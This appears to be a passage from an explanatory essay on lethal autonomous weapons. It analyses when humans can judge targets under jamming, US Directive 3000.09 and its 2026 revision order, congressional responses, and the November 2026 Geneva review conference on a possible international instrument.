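That proviso makes the claim about contact relevant. The table applies it to the earlier cases and the mobile launcher. In each case, the question is whether someone can judge the particular target during the attack or early enough before it.

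| Target | Can a person judge it during the attack? | Would an earlier choice of this target still be valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Truck in a farmyard, link working | Yes | Not needed |
| Truck beside a jammer | Until the last few hundred metres | Usually, for some seconds |
| Oil refinery 1,000 km away | Sometimes | Yes, if the intelligence is current |
| Mobile launcher far behind heavy jamming | Only through a relay or a resistant link | No, if it moves before the weapon arrives |
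| Salvo of missiles | One or two at most | No, because nobody knows which will come |
| Submarine in a busy strait | Rarely | Rarely, unless someone tracked it beforehand |

In the first three rows, telepiloting or terminal guidance can do the job. In the others, an armed force has to let the weapon choose the target, find a more expensive way to keep a person involved, or let the target go. Armies routinely let targets like the launcher go, but this is much harder to accept when the target is a missile about to hit the ship.

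Autonomous weapons are therefore unnecessary in the sense that an armed force could fight without them in most of these cases. But the alternatives require more drones or people, or miss more targets, so "unnecessary" can also mean that these drawbacks are acceptable. Someone who thinks a human decision is a moral duty will accept them even if they are large, while someone who wants a human decision only because it reduces mistakes will want to know how many mistakes it prevents, which the wartime record doesn't show.

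Defenders of an argument like this usually allow narrow exceptions for hard cases. But an exception for weapons that have lost contact would be very wide. It would apply most of the time, because jamming is routine in Ukraine and nearly all wireless underwater weapons lack a link. It would also let the enemy end human control by jamming the link, as would a rule that sends a drone to look for another target when it loses contact.

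Exceptions based on the type of target, the area and the length of time avoid that problem. They would allow a ship to defend itself against missiles, and perhaps allow a vehicle to hunt submarines in an empty stretch of ocean for a day. They wouldn't allow a search for trucks on a road that villagers use, whether or not communications were jammed. The ICRC proposes roughly this approach. Besides the limits on targets described earlier, it wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and to restrict where and for how long the others operate.

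Exceptions would still be hard to police, because the same weapon can often work either way. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, with an operator watching. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that when the drone found a possible target, the operator had to make the final decision. A rule and a setting keep it from being an autonomous weapon, and an army under pressure can change both. Inspecting the drone in peacetime would therefore reveal little about how its owner would use it in war.

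### What American policy requires

The United States has kept autonomous weapons as an option. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, designers must build these weapons so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. Michael Horowitz, who was in charge of the update and co-wrote the automation-bias studies described earlier, told reporters when the Pentagon released it that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive sets conditions for building and using autonomous weapons, including reviews by senior officials.

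The key phrase has no formal definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon and the setting. This lets one standard cover both a ship's gun and a drone over a village, but the text alone doesn't settle whether an officer who activates a weapon and walks away has met it.

The directive also doesn't make clear exactly what a person has to choose. The "specific target group" that an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon could be a particular formation of enemy tanks. *Just Security* imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at such a formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. If they may, nobody has checked whether each tank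 they find belonged to the formation. If they may not, the brigade's choice of target stopped being valid at some point before the drones arrived, and the directive doesn't specify when.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. At present a force could have a person approve every missile and still leave the software that drew up the target list outside the rules for weapons. Minab is a good reason to take the argument seriously, though people had mislabelled the school there before any software processed the data.

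On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, with a review every year after that. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) gives the full text of the order, memorandum NSPM-11. The update must support the deliberate adoption of AI that respects the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's wider policy, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and making AI systems reliable and controllable.

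The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed, and it never uses the phrase "human judgment". Under a strict reading, this standard is hard to meet for weapons that operate without a link, because nobody can monitor or correct a jammed drone on its way to a target or a silent vehicle under the sea. But the definition could also mean only that someone studies the results and fixes the software before the next mission.

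A week later, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a rushed update could weaken safeguards that keep these weapons working as intended and within set areas, let people stop them, and protect them from enemy manipulation (Gallego, 2026). He feared attacks on American troops and allies as well as on civilians. He also warned that an enemy might trick an American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that that country's government would close its bases or airspace to American forces.

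The letter asks how the Pentagon will prevent such incidents, whether it has briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group employs anyone to analyse civilian harm. It doesn't call for a ban or for a human decision on every target. Gallego's complaint is closer to Cummings's position than to Heyns's, because he asks for evidence that the weapons work. In an interview for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he went further and raised the objection Heller found most persuasive, that taking people out of the decision makes killing, and therefore war, easier.

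A Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". But the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator, so the official's claim makes sense only if "in the loop" includes the person who switches the weapon on.

Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was less worried about the revision because he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress could make more difference by writing the human role into law. In July, the Arms Control Association reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). NOTUS reported in June that the Senate's defence bill would forbid the military to plan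 attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment" and would require it to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. The bill takes that phrase from the directive without defining it, so the standard would become law but its meaning would remain unclear.

No revised directive had become public by late November 2026, more than two months after the deadline. One may still exist, since the Pentagon kept its new targeting doctrine from the public and the memorandum called for a classified annex. Meanwhile, the department has pressed ahead with the weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up their adoption, though MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that it won't exist for about another year.

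### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The international debate on autonomous weapons takes place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Delegates at the convention's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, agreed to spend two years developing an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

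Delegations spent most of their effort on the wording. Some refused to accept "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A group of government experts will do the work and recommend what legal status the result should have. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the way to a binding agreement "is still open", Anews reported.

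This was a small step beyond the previous review conference, in 2021. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) described that meeting's mandate as vague. The mandate was to hold ten days of talks the following year to consider proposals and possible measures. The experts have since agreed on elements that an instrument might contain, and their task now is to write one.

Russia led the opposition. According to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, it objected on the first day to the presence of observers, including the European Union and civil-society groups, and this pushed the talks into an informal format. It later demanded changes to parts of the draft report unrelated to autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus, so one government can hold up all the others.

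The United States also opposed a commitment to binding rules, but accounts of its conduct differ. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names it, Russia and Israel as the main obstacles. According to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians had acted in bad faith while the Americans had looked for a compromise. Before the final agreement, Head Topics reported that the United States wanted any negotiations to stretch over five years. In 2021, the United States had proposed a voluntary code of conduct.

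On the other side, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV. More than 100 states asked for new law. France sought a compromise combining binding and voluntary measures. Campaigners had wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published beforehand.

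The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. It noted that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate one the month before. Some governments replied in Geneva that the existing law of war is enough. That law already applies to autonomous weapons, and the ICRC reads it as forbidding many of their uses. But states disagree about when an attack with such a weapon begins and what its user must know, so the law is a weak guide for an officer deciding whether to launch one.

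The dispute in Geneva is therefore mostly about which autonomous weapons to prohibit, how tightly to restrict the rest and whether the rules should be legally binding. The conference president said it would become clear over the next two years which weapons the law of war can prohibit and which it can only regulate. If the consensus rule blocks agreement again, the states that want a treaty could write one outside the convention, as others did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They wouldn't need Russian or American consent, but the treaty wouldn't bind either country unless it joined.
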